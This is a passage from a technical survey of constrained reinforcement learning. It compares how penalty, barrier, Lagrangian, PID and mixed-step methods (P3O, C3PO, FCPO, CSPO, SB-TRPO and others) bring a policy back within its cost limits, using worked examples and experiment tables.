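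When the common descent direction vanishes, LOCU doesn't move. From $x = 3$ it stops at 1, where protecting the first constraint prevents any progress on the second. From $x = -2$ it would stop at 0, where protecting the second prevents progress on the first. The starting point therefore determines which constraint the final policy satisfies, and a designer probably wouldn't have chosen to decide it that way.

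Sequential repair keeps updating the policy without making progress. CRPO would accept the point $x = 0.5$ if its tolerance were at least 0.5. With a smaller tolerance, no policy passes the test, so the list of saved policies stays empty and CRPO has no policy to return at the end of training.

The penalty reaches a compromise because it never requires any constraint to hold. The sum $(1-x)^2 + x^2$ is lowest at 0.5, where both violations are 0.5. Tripling the weight on the first term would move the minimum to 0.75. Squaring matters because the unsquared violations add up to 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the reward would determine $x$ within that range. Lagrange multipliers that keep rising while their constraints are violated wouldn't settle in this problem. At $x = 0.5$, for instance, both would grow without limit.

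A quadratic program can be made to compromise in the same way by giving each inequality its own variable $s_i \ge 0$:

$$b_i^T\Delta + c_i \le s_i.$$

This program always has a solution, because a large enough $s_i$ satisfies any inequality. The solver keeps these variables as small as possible. Lim and Yoo compared LOCU with two such programs. One minimises the total of the $s_i$ over all constraints. The other allows $s_i$ only for constraints that the policy currently violates and strictly enforces the rest. In the example, all points from 0 to 1 are equally good under the first program, while the second, like LOCU, gets stuck at the boundary of whichever constraint it satisfied first.

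None of these outcomes proves that the constraints are incompatible. A neural-network policy may also stall at a local minimum, or make no visible progress because the gradients almost cancel or the estimates are too noisy. The designer can check for incompatibility by training with each constraint on its own and then with pairs. If every constraint is achievable alone but a certain pair is never achievable together, that pair's thresholds are the first thing to reconsider.

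## When does a penalty term bring the policy back?

A penalty method adds the constraint violation to the training objective, so that ordinary gradient steps account for both violation and reward. It needs no infeasibility test or separate recovery rule, because the penalised objective is defined whether or not the policy satisfies its constraints. Whether the policy returns to the feasible set depends on the penalty weight. If the weight is too small, the policy stays in violation permanently, while a very large weight magnifies the surrogates' errors. Some algorithms fix the weight in advance, and others raise it for as long as the violation lasts.

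### A hinge for each constraint

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed P3O, which minimises

$$\ell(\theta) + \kappa \sum_i \max\left(0,\, v_i(\theta)\right).$$

Here $\ell$ is the surrogate for the negative reward, and $v_i$ is the predicted violation of constraint $i$, which is the current violation $c_i$ plus the predicted change in cost. The function $\max(0, v)$, called a hinge, is zero while the constraint holds and increases linearly with the violation. All constraints share the weight $\kappa$.

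P3O builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular successor to TRPO that needs neither $H$ nor its inverse. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a fixed band, usually 0.8 to 1.2. P3O clips the cost terms in the same way. If an action leads to more cost than average, the penalty lowers its probability, but has no further effect once that probability is 20% below the old policy's. One batch of experience therefore produces only limited recovery, however large the violation.

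### How large the weight has to be

Every constraint has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i^*$ at the best feasible policy. It measures how much reward the agent would gain for each unit the constraint's threshold is loosened, for small changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the penalty weight $\kappa$ is at least as large as every $\lambda_i^*$. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact because a finite weight is enough.

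The proof compares any policy $\theta$ with the best feasible policy $\theta^*$:

$$\ell(\theta) + \kappa\sum_i \max(0, v_i(\theta)) \;\ge\; \ell(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i^* v_i(\theta) \;\ge\; \ell(\theta^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\kappa$ is at least as large as each multiplier and a hinge is never smaller than the violation. The second holds because $\theta^*$ minimises the Lagrangian, which is the loss plus the weighted violations. All hinges are zero at $\theta^*$, so no policy has a lower penalised loss.

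At the best feasible point of the running example, $(0, 1.98)$, only constraint 1 is active, and its multiplier is about 2.22. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalised loss has its minimum at $(-1.87, 1.23)$, the same point as the unpenalised loss. Training would settle there and permanently violate constraint 1 by 1.87. The minimum stays there with $\kappa = 2$, but with $\kappa = 3$ it is at the best feasible point.

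At exactly the critical weight, every point on the line between these two has the same penalised loss of 4.14, so most of the minimisers are infeasible. The theorem's condition is therefore slightly too weak, because it allows $\kappa$ to equal the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves a version for convex problems that requires $\kappa$ to be strictly larger.

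Convexity is the more serious condition. Suppose that reward rises by only 0.5 per unit of cost near the boundary, so the multiplier is 0.5, but some policy with a violation of 2 earns 10 more reward than any feasible one. A penalty weight of 1 is twice the multiplier, but the penalised objective still favours the unsafe policy because the penalty subtracts only 2 from its extra reward. This can't happen with finitely many states and actions and no restriction on the form of the policy, because the constrained problem is then a linear program in the frequencies of the state-action pairs. The problem need not be convex in a neural network's parameters, so there the theorem suggests a size for $\kappa$ but doesn't guarantee that it will be large enough.

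A finite weight is enough with the hinge penalty because the hinge's slope stays constant as the violation shrinks. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}v^2$, gets flatter as the violation shrinks, until its push toward the constraint only balances the reward's push away from it. In the running example, this happens at a violation of $2.22/\kappa$ if $\kappa$ is above about 1.2. A weight of 3 leaves a violation of 0.74 and a weight of 30 leaves 0.074, but no finite weight removes it completely.

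### The price of a large weight

It would be easy to choose an enormous $\kappa$ if the surrogates were exact. Zhang and colleagues show that with $m$ constraints, the penalised surrogate is off by at most

$$(1 + \kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage in any state, for reward or cost, and $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. With two constraints and $\kappa = 20$, this bound is 41 times as large as it would be without a penalty. To keep it at the same level, the trust region would have to shrink by a factor of 41 squared, or about 1,700.

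P3O handles this trade-off in one of two ways. It can multiply $\kappa$ by a constant after each gradient step, up to a maximum, and stop the update when the policy leaves the trust region. Or it can rescale the advantages to have a standard deviation of about 1 and keep $\kappa$ fixed, at 20 in the main experiments. Rescaling makes one value of $\kappa$ usable across tasks, but the effective weight on cost becomes $\kappa$ times the ratio of the spread of the reward advantages to that of the cost advantages. This ratio changes as the policy learns, so a $\kappa$ that is above the critical level early in training could in principle be below it later.

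### When the hinges work against each other

Exactness concerns where training ends up, so an exact penalty can still reduce the violations unevenly along the way. At the start of the running example, both hinges are active, so the penalty pushes the policy against the sum of the two cost gradients, $(0, -2)$. This is the same step as in Lim and Yoo's CPO baseline, and it leaves the violation of constraint 1 at 2.5 while reducing that of constraint 2.

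Increasing $\kappa$ doesn't help, since it multiplies both hinges. The reward term makes the result slightly worse. With $\kappa = 3$, the first full step raises the violation of constraint 1 to 2.63. A separate weight for each constraint would help. If constraint 1 had twice the weight of constraint 2, a full step along the penalty's gradient would lower the violation of constraint 1 by 0.45 and that of constraint 2 by 1.34.

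If we ignore reward and make each update a single gradient step of length 1, the hinge penalties take seven updates to reach the feasible set. The first two updates repair constraint 2. The third moves the point towards satisfying constraint 1 but violates constraint 2 again, and the point keeps zigzagging until the seventh update takes it to $(0.05, 0.89)$. One-at-a-time repair takes nine updates and gradient integration takes four. P3O takes several smaller gradient steps per batch, which would reduce the zigzagging.

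### P3O's own experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which first computes the best policy ignoring the network and then fits the network to it. They used a four-legged robot on the Circle task, with a cost threshold of 50, and a point-shaped robot on the Gather task, with a threshold of 0.5. They averaged each result over five training runs.

| | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
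|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle: reward | 253.9 | 214.5 | 189.8 | 232.1 |
| Circle: cost (limit 50) | 46.2 | 57.7 | 27.7 | 34.5 |
| Gather: reward | 4.57 | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.14 |
| Gather: cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks. On Circle, this was partly because it used more of the allowed cost than PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which stayed well below the limit. On Gather, its average cost was marginally above the limit, so the claim that it strictly satisfies the constraints is a little too strong. CPO exceeded the limit on both tasks even after its learning curves levelled off.

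A navigation task with two constraints gives more evidence about recovery. The robot has to reach a target while keeping the cost of contact with hazards within 25 and the cost of contact with pillars within 20. At the start it breaks the hazard limit but hardly ever reaches a pillar. As it learns to move faster, the pillar limit becomes harder to keep. P3O met both limits by the end of training. When the researchers left either cost out of the objective, the robot exceeded the limit on that cost but kept to the other.

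This shows that the same objective can repair one constraint while keeping another from being broken later. The only baseline on this task was PPO without constraints, so the result doesn't show how P3O compares with other methods on several constraints. The paper also doesn't report whether the two cost gradients conflicted.

### Barriers that stop at the boundary

A barrier penalises the policy for coming close to a threshold, before any violation happens. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2020, adds to the reward objective the term

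$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(d_i - J_{C_i}(\pi)\right)$$

for every constraint. The term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its threshold, and the parameter $t$ controls how close the policy can come before it matters. With $t = 10$, a barrier on constraint 1 would stop the running example at about $x_1 = 0.045$, just inside the feasible set.

IPO cannot recover from a violation on its own. If the threshold is 25 and the cost is 35, its penalty term contains the logarithm of $-10$, which has no real value. IPO therefore needs a feasible starting policy, and another algorithm to restore feasibility if a noisy update crosses the boundary.

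Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, extend the barrier past the boundary. (They abbreviate their method to PCPO, the same as the projection method.) With $v$ for the predicted violation, which is negative inside the feasible set, their penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(v) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-v) & \text{if } v \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[4pt] \tau v - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

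Just before the boundary, the curve becomes a straight line of slope $\tau$. An infeasible policy therefore gets the same kind of push as under P3O, with $\tau$ in place of $\kappa$, and the same condition applies. With $\tau = 2$, the running example would remain in violation because the slope never reaches 2.22. With $\tau = 5$, the point would return and settle about 0.09 inside the boundary of constraint 1.

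The paper also states that, from any initial policy, the method has a lower cumulative violation than Lagrangian methods, by a gap that grows without limit. That can't be true in general if violation means the amount above the threshold, because both totals are zero when the threshold is so loose that neither method exceeds it. The proposition must depend on further assumptions about the problem.

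Exterior penalties take the opposite approach to barriers and act only outside the feasible set. P3O's hinge is one example. Exterior penalty policy optimization (EPO), from 2024, mixes a hinge with a square. In the formulation that Belouadah and colleagues give, the penalty for a violation $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(a v + (1-a)v^2\right),$$

where a separate network adapts the mixture and $\mu$ shrinks during training. With an even mixture, the slope is 10.5 divided by $\mu$ at a violation of 10 but only 0.6 divided by $\mu$ at a violation of 0.1. EPO therefore pushes hard when the policy is far outside and gently when it is close. The linear part still matters near the boundary, because it alone can make the penalty exact. For the running example, an even mixture would need $\mu$ below about 0.225.

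### A barrier inside and a hinge outside

Milosevic and colleagues wanted a method that is as cautious as a barrier but still works outside the feasible set. Their earlier algorithm, C-TRPO, builds a barrier into the trust region, so the region contains only safe policies. If the current policy is infeasible, no such region exists, and C-TRPO has to minimise cost while ignoring reward, much as CPO does.

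Their newer algorithm, Central Path PPO or C3PO, replaces the barrier with a moving hinge. Let $b = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the cost budget that the current policy has left, and let $\Delta J_C$ be the predicted change in cost. The penalty is

$$\kappa\,\max\left(0,\; \Delta J_C - \min(b,\, w b)\right), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

With a threshold of 25 and a cost of 15, the budget is 10. The experiments use $w = 0.05$, so an update may raise the cost by 0.5 before the penalty applies. At a cost of 24, it may raise the cost by only 0.05. Even a policy that raises the cost by the full amount allowed at each update takes 14 updates to halve its distance from the threshold.

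If the cost is 35, the budget is $-10$. The smaller of $-10$ and $-0.5$ is $-10$, so the penalty remains active until the surrogate predicts that the whole violation is gone. This is the same as P3O's hinge, so C3PO recovers in the same way as P3O. The two differ after recovery, when C3PO lets a policy that has just come back inside its limit raise its cost only slightly, which should make another violation less likely.

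The paper shows that a suitable $w$ gives the same solutions as the barrier for updates that raise the cost. A $w$ of 0.05 corresponds to a very tight barrier, with a divergence limit of about 0.0013. The equivalence doesn't apply to updates that lower the cost, but a barrier would only slow the policy down in that case.

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on eight simulated robot tasks, with one constraint, a cost threshold of 25 and five training runs per task. Final costs were below the threshold on six tasks, in one case as low as 1.2, but reached 37.9 and 53.4 on the other two. A penalty weight below the critical level could explain both failures, but so could errors in the cost estimates. CPO also exceeded the threshold on these two tasks, at 28.2 and 33.5, so they are difficult for other methods too.

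### Solving the penalised problem inside the trust region

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO) combines P3O's penalty with an explicit trust region. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each constraint a slack variable $\xi_i$ and solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\; \ell(\theta) + \sigma\sum_i \max(0, -\xi_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\theta) + \xi_i = 0, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta,$$

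where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence from the current policy. The equation forces $\xi_i$ to equal $-v_i$, so the penalty is the same sum of hinges as before. As in the compromise programs that Lim and Yoo tested, the extra variables make the problem solvable from any policy. They also let a standard technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers, split the problem into simpler parts.

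Where the hinges meet, solving the problem gives a different result from taking one gradient step on it. The table compares the two on the running example, with a penalty so large that reward hardly matters.

| Update | Gradient step: point | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 | Best point in trust region | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(-2.50, -3.00)$ | 2.50 | 3.50 | $(-2.50, -3.00)$ | 2.50 | 3.50 |
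| 1 | $(-2.50, -2.00)$ | 2.50 | 1.50 | $(-2.50, -2.00)$ | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | $(-2.50, -1.00)$ | 2.50 | none | $(-2.14, -1.07)$ | 2.14 | none |
| 3 | $(-1.50, -1.00)$ | 1.50 | 0.50 | $(-1.24, -0.62)$ | 1.24 | none |
| 4 | $(-1.50, 0)$ | 1.50 | none | $(-0.35, -0.17)$ | 0.35 | none |
| 5 | $(-0.50, 0)$ | 0.50 | none | $(0, 0)$ | none | none |
| 6 | $(0.50, 0)$ | none | 0.50 | | | |
| 7 | $(0.05, 0.89)$ | none | none | | | |

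The exact solution reaches the boundary of constraint 2 at the second update and then follows it to the origin. It takes five updates, one more than gradient integration. But its violations over the run total 7.7, slightly less than gradient integration's 8.0, because each update minimises the sum of the violations. The total for the single gradient steps is 11.0.

Sun and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FCPO never increases the total violation, from any initial policy, if $\sigma$ is large enough. The idea is that the current policy is always one of the candidates. Any update must therefore do at least as well as standing still:

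$$-J(\pi_{k+1}) + \sigma V_{k+1} \;\le\; -J(\pi_k) + \sigma V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of the violations. From this inequality alone, the total violation can rise by no more than the gain in reward divided by $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 20$, an update that gains 10 in reward could add at most 0.5.

The guarantee covers the sum, so one violation may grow while another shrinks. The sum may also stay the same, so the guarantee rules out an increase but does not prove recovery. The idealised algorithm subtracts a worst-case error from every predicted improvement, which Sun and colleagues say can make the steps very small. The practical algorithm uses the trust region instead, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

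### A weight that has to catch up

All these methods need someone to guess a weight above an unknown multiplier. Primal-dual methods learn the multiplier during training. After each policy update they set

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the dual learning rate, and the next policy update maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The designer no longer has to know the right weight, but the policy has to wait for it.

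Suppose the threshold is 25, the cost stays at 35 and $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.01. The multiplier then grows by 0.1 per update, so it takes 20 updates to rise from 0 to 2. If the cost then falls to 20, the multiplier shrinks by 0.05 per update and takes 40 updates to return to 0. During those updates, it still penalizes the policy for a cost that is already 5 below the limit. P3O's hinge penalty would have dropped to zero as soon as the constraint held.

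The delay also makes the cost oscillate. In a simple model, reward raises the cost by 2 per update and each unit of the multiplier lowers it by 1, so a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost steady. Starting from a cost of 35 and a multiplier of 0, the cost rises to 47 before the multiplier is large enough to lower it. It falls to the threshold at the 27th update. By then the multiplier is 4.2, more than twice what is needed to hold the cost steady, so the cost keeps falling to about 3 before it rises again.

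Some violation is unavoidable with this rule. The multiplier can grow only while the policy violates the constraint, so the violations of all updates together must add up to at least

$$\frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda}$$

before the multiplier reaches its final value $\lambda^*$ from its initial value $\lambda_0$. In the simple model this minimum is $2/0.01 = 200$. The oscillation more than doubles it, to about 420 by the time the cost first reaches the threshold. A higher learning rate lowers the minimum but makes the multiplier more sensitive to noise, and a higher initial value makes early training more cautious.

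### PID control

The PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, makes the multiplier respond sooner. With $c_k$ for the violation at update $k$, negative if the cost is below the threshold, the rule is

$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, c_k + K_I \sum_{t \le k} c_t + K_D \max(0,\, c_k - c_{k-1})\right).$$

The middle term, the integral, acts like the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds immediately to the current violation and vanishes when the violation ends. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, adds to the multiplier while the cost is rising, so it can respond before much violation has accumulated. If the cost rises from 31 to 35 and $K_D$ is 0.5, the derivative term adds 2 to the multiplier.

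In the simple model, combining a proportional gain of 0.2 with an integral gain of 0.01 sets the multiplier to 2.1 at the first update. The cost never rises above 35 and approaches the threshold without overshooting. It takes about 40 updates to come within 1 of the threshold, which is longer than the ordinary multiplier takes to first reach it. But the violations add up to only 200, the minimum for this integral gain, and the agent doesn't sacrifice reward afterwards by pushing the cost far below the threshold.

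The PID method also divides the objective by $1 + \lambda$, which keeps a large multiplier from making the policy updates too large. With a multiplier of 4, reward gets a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8.

PID control replaces one setting with three. Suitable gains depend on how strongly the cost responds to the multiplier, which differs between tasks and changes during training. If each unit of the multiplier moved the cost ten times as far, one update with a gain of 0.2 would make twice the correction needed to remove a violation.

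Augmented Lagrangian methods give a similar rule by adding a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. The cost gradient then has the weight $\max(0, \lambda + \rho c)$, where $\rho$ is the coefficient of the squared penalty and acts as a proportional gain. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the weight is 4 at a violation of 10 and reaches zero only when the cost is 10 below the threshold. Usually, $\rho$ is also the multiplier's learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues object that one number then controls both the immediate response and the growth of the multiplier, which can lead to aggressive growth and oscillation.

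### CSPO: a correction scaled by the slope

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization) to set the proportional gain from the slope of the cost. They begin with the shortest step that reaches the linearised boundary and keep only a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$\Delta = -\alpha\,\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}\,b,$$

with $b$ again standing for the gradient of the cost. The step removes the same fraction of the predicted violation whatever the slope.

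CSPO doesn't take this step directly. It adds to the loss a penalty whose downhill direction at the current policy is exactly $\Delta$:

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,\max(0, v(\theta))^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\|b\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm computes $w$ once per batch and holds it fixed while it updates the policy. It also keeps an ordinary multiplier, so the total weight on the cost gradient, which the paper calls the effective multiplier, is

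$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,w\,\max(0, v).$$

This is a proportional controller with a gain of $\alpha/\|b\|^2$. In the Circle illustration, the violation was 10, and a step of length 1 could lower the steep cost by 20 or the flat cost by 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, CSPO adds 0.0125 to the multiplier on the steep cost and 1.25 to the multiplier on the flat one. The second addition is 100 times larger because the flat cost's gradient is ten times shorter and its boundary is ten times further away. A fixed gain would be too strong for the steep cost or too weak for the flat one.

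The penalty also does not depend on the units of cost, because doubling a cost and its threshold quadruples the squared violation but divides $w$ by four. Its influence does depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards were ten times as large, the same correction would have a tenth of the influence.

With several constraints, CSPO adds a separate correction for each. At the start of the running example with $\alpha = 1$, the corrections are $(2.5, 0)$ and $(-0.7, 1.4)$, which add up to $(1.8, 1.4)$. A step of length 1 in this direction lowers the violations by 0.79 and 0.44, so CSPO avoids the stalemate between P3O's equal hinges. But CSPO doesn't account for the angle between gradients, so two strongly opposed constraints can still undo each other's progress if one boundary is much further away. The published experiments use one constraint per task.

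In practice, the scaling is most vulnerable to errors in the gradient estimate. An estimate half as long as the true gradient makes $w$ four times too large. CSPO therefore limits $w$ to a fixed range and averages it over recent updates. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling may still become unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

### What CSPO's theory covers

A squared penalty alone would leave some violation. CSPO avoids this because its multiplier can balance the reward gradient without the penalty's help once the policy is feasible. At a feasible policy, $q$ and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty does not change the constrained problem or its stationary points, which are the feasible policies where the gradients of the reward and active constraints balance. In the running example, the multiplier would have to settle at 2.22 with or without the penalty.

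CSPO updates its multiplier by the ordinary rule, so the lower bound on total violation applies to it too, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The penalty can prevent the overshooting that pushes total violation above that bound, but it can't lower the bound.

Suppose training in the running example has settled at the point of lowest loss, where constraint 1 is violated by 1.87. Let the multiplier start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.035, and let the policy settle fully after each update. An ordinary multiplier needs 34 updates to pass 2.22, and the point then jumps to the feasible set. With $\alpha = 0.85$, CSPO's penalty supplies 1.59 of that weight immediately, so the point starts moving after 10 updates. But the penalty weakens as the violation shrinks, so the violation then falls by only about 4% per update. Over the whole run, the violations add up to about 63 in both cases, so starting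 recovery earlier doesn't necessarily reduce the total violation. The loss in this example has an unusually sharp minimum, and the ordinary multiplier can't overshoot because the policy settles fully each time, so the comparison doesn't cover the situation CSPO was built for.

Belouadah and colleagues also prove that a small enough gradient step lowers the violation if

$$c > \frac{G_R\,G_C}{\alpha\,w\,\|b\|^2} \approx \frac{G_R\,G_C}{\alpha},$$

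where $G_R$ and $G_C$ are upper limits on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. Below this level, reward may push the cost up faster than the penalty pushes it down. If $G_R G_C$ were 10, the guarantee would begin at a violation of about 12 for $\alpha = 0.85$ and about 33 for $\alpha = 0.3$, the two values that the paper uses for walking and navigation tasks. For constraint 1 of the running example, $G_R$ is 4 and $G_C$ is 1. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, the guarantee never covers violations below 4, which is consistent with the point getting stuck at 1.87 while the multiplier is small.

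The condition is pessimistic because it assumes that reward pulls in the worst possible direction and leaves out the multiplier's contribution. The violation can therefore fall well below this level, particularly once the multiplier has grown.

A further result is that CSPO approaches a point where the violation and the gradient of the Lagrangian are both at most $\varepsilon$, in a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$. This relies on a general theorem about a fixed objective, but CSPO's objective changes whenever the algorithm recomputes $w$. The result also assumes exact gradients with known limits, and halving $\varepsilon$ would take 64 times as many updates, so it is of little use for predicting how soon a particular policy will recover.

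## How much reward should be given up during recovery?

Recovery can treat reward in three ways. An update can ignore reward until the policy is nearly feasible, as CPO's recovery step does. It can keep only the part of the reward gradient that doesn't raise the cost. Or it can follow a weighted combination of the reward and cost objectives.

Ignoring reward can make recovery faster, because any part of a step spent on reward can prolong the violation. On a physical robot, a longer violation may cause damage. In a simulator, it wastes little more than computing time, and *SB-TRPO* explicitly assumes that training happens in simulation or a similarly controlled setting.

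The argument for keeping reward during recovery is that the quickest way to lower a cost is often to stop doing the task. *SB-TRPO* gives a small example in which an agent can enter a room where one action earns a reward and the other causes a cost, and the cost threshold is zero. The best policy always enters and picks the safe action. A pure cost step makes the unsafe action less likely, but it never makes entering more likely, because that would raise the cost. If the initial policy enters 30% of the time, CPO will never earn more than 30% of the best safe reward.

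This trap depends on the threshold being zero. The KL limit stops any probability from reaching exactly zero, so the policy remains infeasible and CPO never returns to its ordinary update. With a positive threshold, the policy would eventually become feasible and could learn to enter the room again. The loss would then be temporary, although relearning a difficult skill can take a long time.

### What reward does to each constraint in the running example

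At the start of the running example, a full reward step lowers the violation of constraint 2 by about 2.2, nearly as much as a step dedicated to repairing it, but raises the violation of constraint 1 by 0.32. Ignoring reward during recovery therefore gives up useful progress on constraint 2, although following it makes the violation of constraint 1 worse.

Most of the methods below handle one cost at a time, so the table treats constraint 1 as the only safety constraint and shows how one update affects everything else. The PCRPO and CCPO steps have length 1.

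| Rule | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.50 | 3.50 | 14.4 |
| Cost only | 1.50 | 4.50 | 15.8 |
| Fixed mixture, three quarters on cost | 1.83 | 3.70 | 14.5 |
| SB-TRPO, $\beta = 0.75$ | 1.75 | 3.89 | 14.8 |
| CCPO | 1.92 | 2.46 | 12.3 |
| PCRPO, inside its slack band | 2.28 | 1.78 | 11.2 |
| Reward only | 2.82 | 1.28 | 10.7 |

### ACPO: a mixed recovery step

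*ACPO* (2023), by Akhil Agnihotri, Rahul Jain and Haipeng Luo, adapts CPO to tasks without a natural end, where the constraint limits the long-run average cost per time step. Discounting suits such tasks poorly. Agnihotri (2025) explains in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that the usual formulas for comparing two policies break down as the discount factor approaches 1. ACPO replaces them with a bound that depends on how changing the policy affects its long-run distribution of states.

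For a single violated constraint, ACPO adds the reward gradient to CPO's recovery step. The stated aim is to recover while keeping the new policy's reward close to the old one's. A line search then looks for a feasible policy. With a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1, one can write such a mixture as

$$\Delta = t\,\Delta_c + (1-t)\,\Delta_r.$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is CPO's recovery step and $\Delta_r$ is the full reward step that PCPO takes first. Both end on the edge of the trust region, so every mixture of them stays inside it. Setting $t = 1$ gives CPO's rule.

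How much a given $t$ helps recovery depends on the angle between the two steps. Let $\rho$ now stand for the cosine of that angle, measured with $H$. According to the linear model, the mixture achieves a share $t + (1-t)\rho$ of the largest possible cost reduction and $(1-t) + t\rho$ of the largest possible reward gain. The two shares add up to $1 + \rho$ whatever $t$ is. For constraint 2, $\rho$ is 0.99, so any mixture achieves nearly all of both. For constraint 1, $\rho$ is $-0.32$, so the shares add up to only 0.68, and increasing one reduces the other by the same amount.

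Any $t$ above one half lowers the predicted cost, even if the two steps point in exactly opposite directions, but the size of the reduction varies a lot. With $t = 0.75$, the mixture achieves 67% of the possible cost reduction at $\rho = -0.32$ and 53% at $\rho = -0.9$. With $t = 0.5$, it would achieve only 5% at $\rho = -0.9$.

Agnihotri reports that ACPO outperformed earlier methods. But the algorithms also differ in their objectives and bounds, so a designer can't determine from this comparison how much the mixed recovery step contributed or which $t$ to use.

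### SB-TRPO: a guaranteed share of the cost reduction

In *SB-TRPO*, the designer sets the required share of the possible cost reduction, called the safety bias $\beta$, instead of the weight. The update solves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^T\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad b^T\Delta \le \beta\, b^T\Delta_c, \qquad \tfrac12\Delta^T H\Delta \le \delta.$$

The problem always has a solution because $\Delta_c$ satisfies both conditions. With $\beta = 1$, the update is CPO's recovery step as long as the policy cannot become feasible in one step.

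The practical algorithm only searches among mixtures $(1-\mu)\Delta_r + \mu\Delta_c$ and picks the smallest weight on cost that meets the requirement. In terms of the cosine, this is

$$\mu = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta - \rho}{1 - \rho}\right).$$

SB-TRPO therefore mixes the reward step with a cost-reducing step, and the weight on the cost-reducing step depends on how much the two conflict. If the reward step already lowers the cost enough, as it would for constraint 2, that weight is zero and the update is just the reward step.

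When $\mu$ is positive, the step achieves a share $1 + \rho - \beta$ of the possible reward gain. Reward therefore rises as long as $\beta < 1 + \rho$. At $\beta = 0.75$, it rises if the angle between the two steps is below about 104 degrees. The paper's theorem guarantees a reward gain only up to 90 degrees. For constraint 1 the angle is 109 degrees, so the loss still rises, but by 0.4 instead of the 1.4 under a pure cost step.

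Restricting the search to mixtures can leave part of the trust region unused. The step in this example has a length of only 0.77, and the line search can shorten a step but can't lengthen it. The exact solution would lower the violation of constraint 1 by the same 0.75 and use the rest of the trust region to reduce the loss to 13.0. The paper rejects the exact solution because its coefficients are fragile when $H$ is large or ill-conditioned. That is a reasonable concern given PCPO's trouble with $H^{-1}b$, but in a mild conflict like this one, the restriction gives up a good deal of reward.

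The first of SB-TRPO's two theorems concerns an idealised update that uses true costs and rewards and searches over all policies in the trust region. With finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest possible value from any initial policy. If $\beta$ is strictly below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value that any lowest-cost policy can achieve. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the time spent in violation. Under the second theorem, which covers the practical mixture and assumes exact gradients, a small enough step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero.

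Both results suit a threshold of zero, which SB-TRPO was designed for. The method has no rule for when to stop lowering the cost once the policy has met a positive threshold, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

### What a higher safety bias costs

The cleanest measurement of the trade-off comes from a version of SB-TRPO with a learned critic. The researchers ran it with two values of $\beta$ on simulated robots, averaging over five training runs. They counted an episode as safe if it had zero cost, and calculated a "safe reward" that counts every unsafe episode as zero.

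| Task | $\beta = 0.75$: safe reward | Safe episodes | $\beta = 0.8$: safe reward | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 5.9 | 40% | 2.3 | 62% |
| Point Goal | 5.0 | 51% | 1.7 | 69% |
| Car Circle | 10.2 | 96% | 8.0 | 99% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.67 | 100% | 18 | 98% |

In the Goal tasks, where a robot has to reach a target among hazards, changing $\beta$ by 0.05 made about a fifth of all episodes safe but cut the safe reward by more than half. The reward per safe episode fell even more, since more episodes counted towards the average. On Car Goal, the reward per safe episode fell from about 15 to about 4. The swimmer showed the opposite result, but its reward varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 35 around a mean of 18) that this is weak evidence.

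These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that SB-TRPO isn't overly sensitive to $\beta$. That conclusion comes from a wider sweep, from 0.6 to 0.9, in which reward and safety traded off along a nearly straight line. This makes tuning predictable, but a designer who wants a particular level of safety would still have to find the right $\beta$ for each task.

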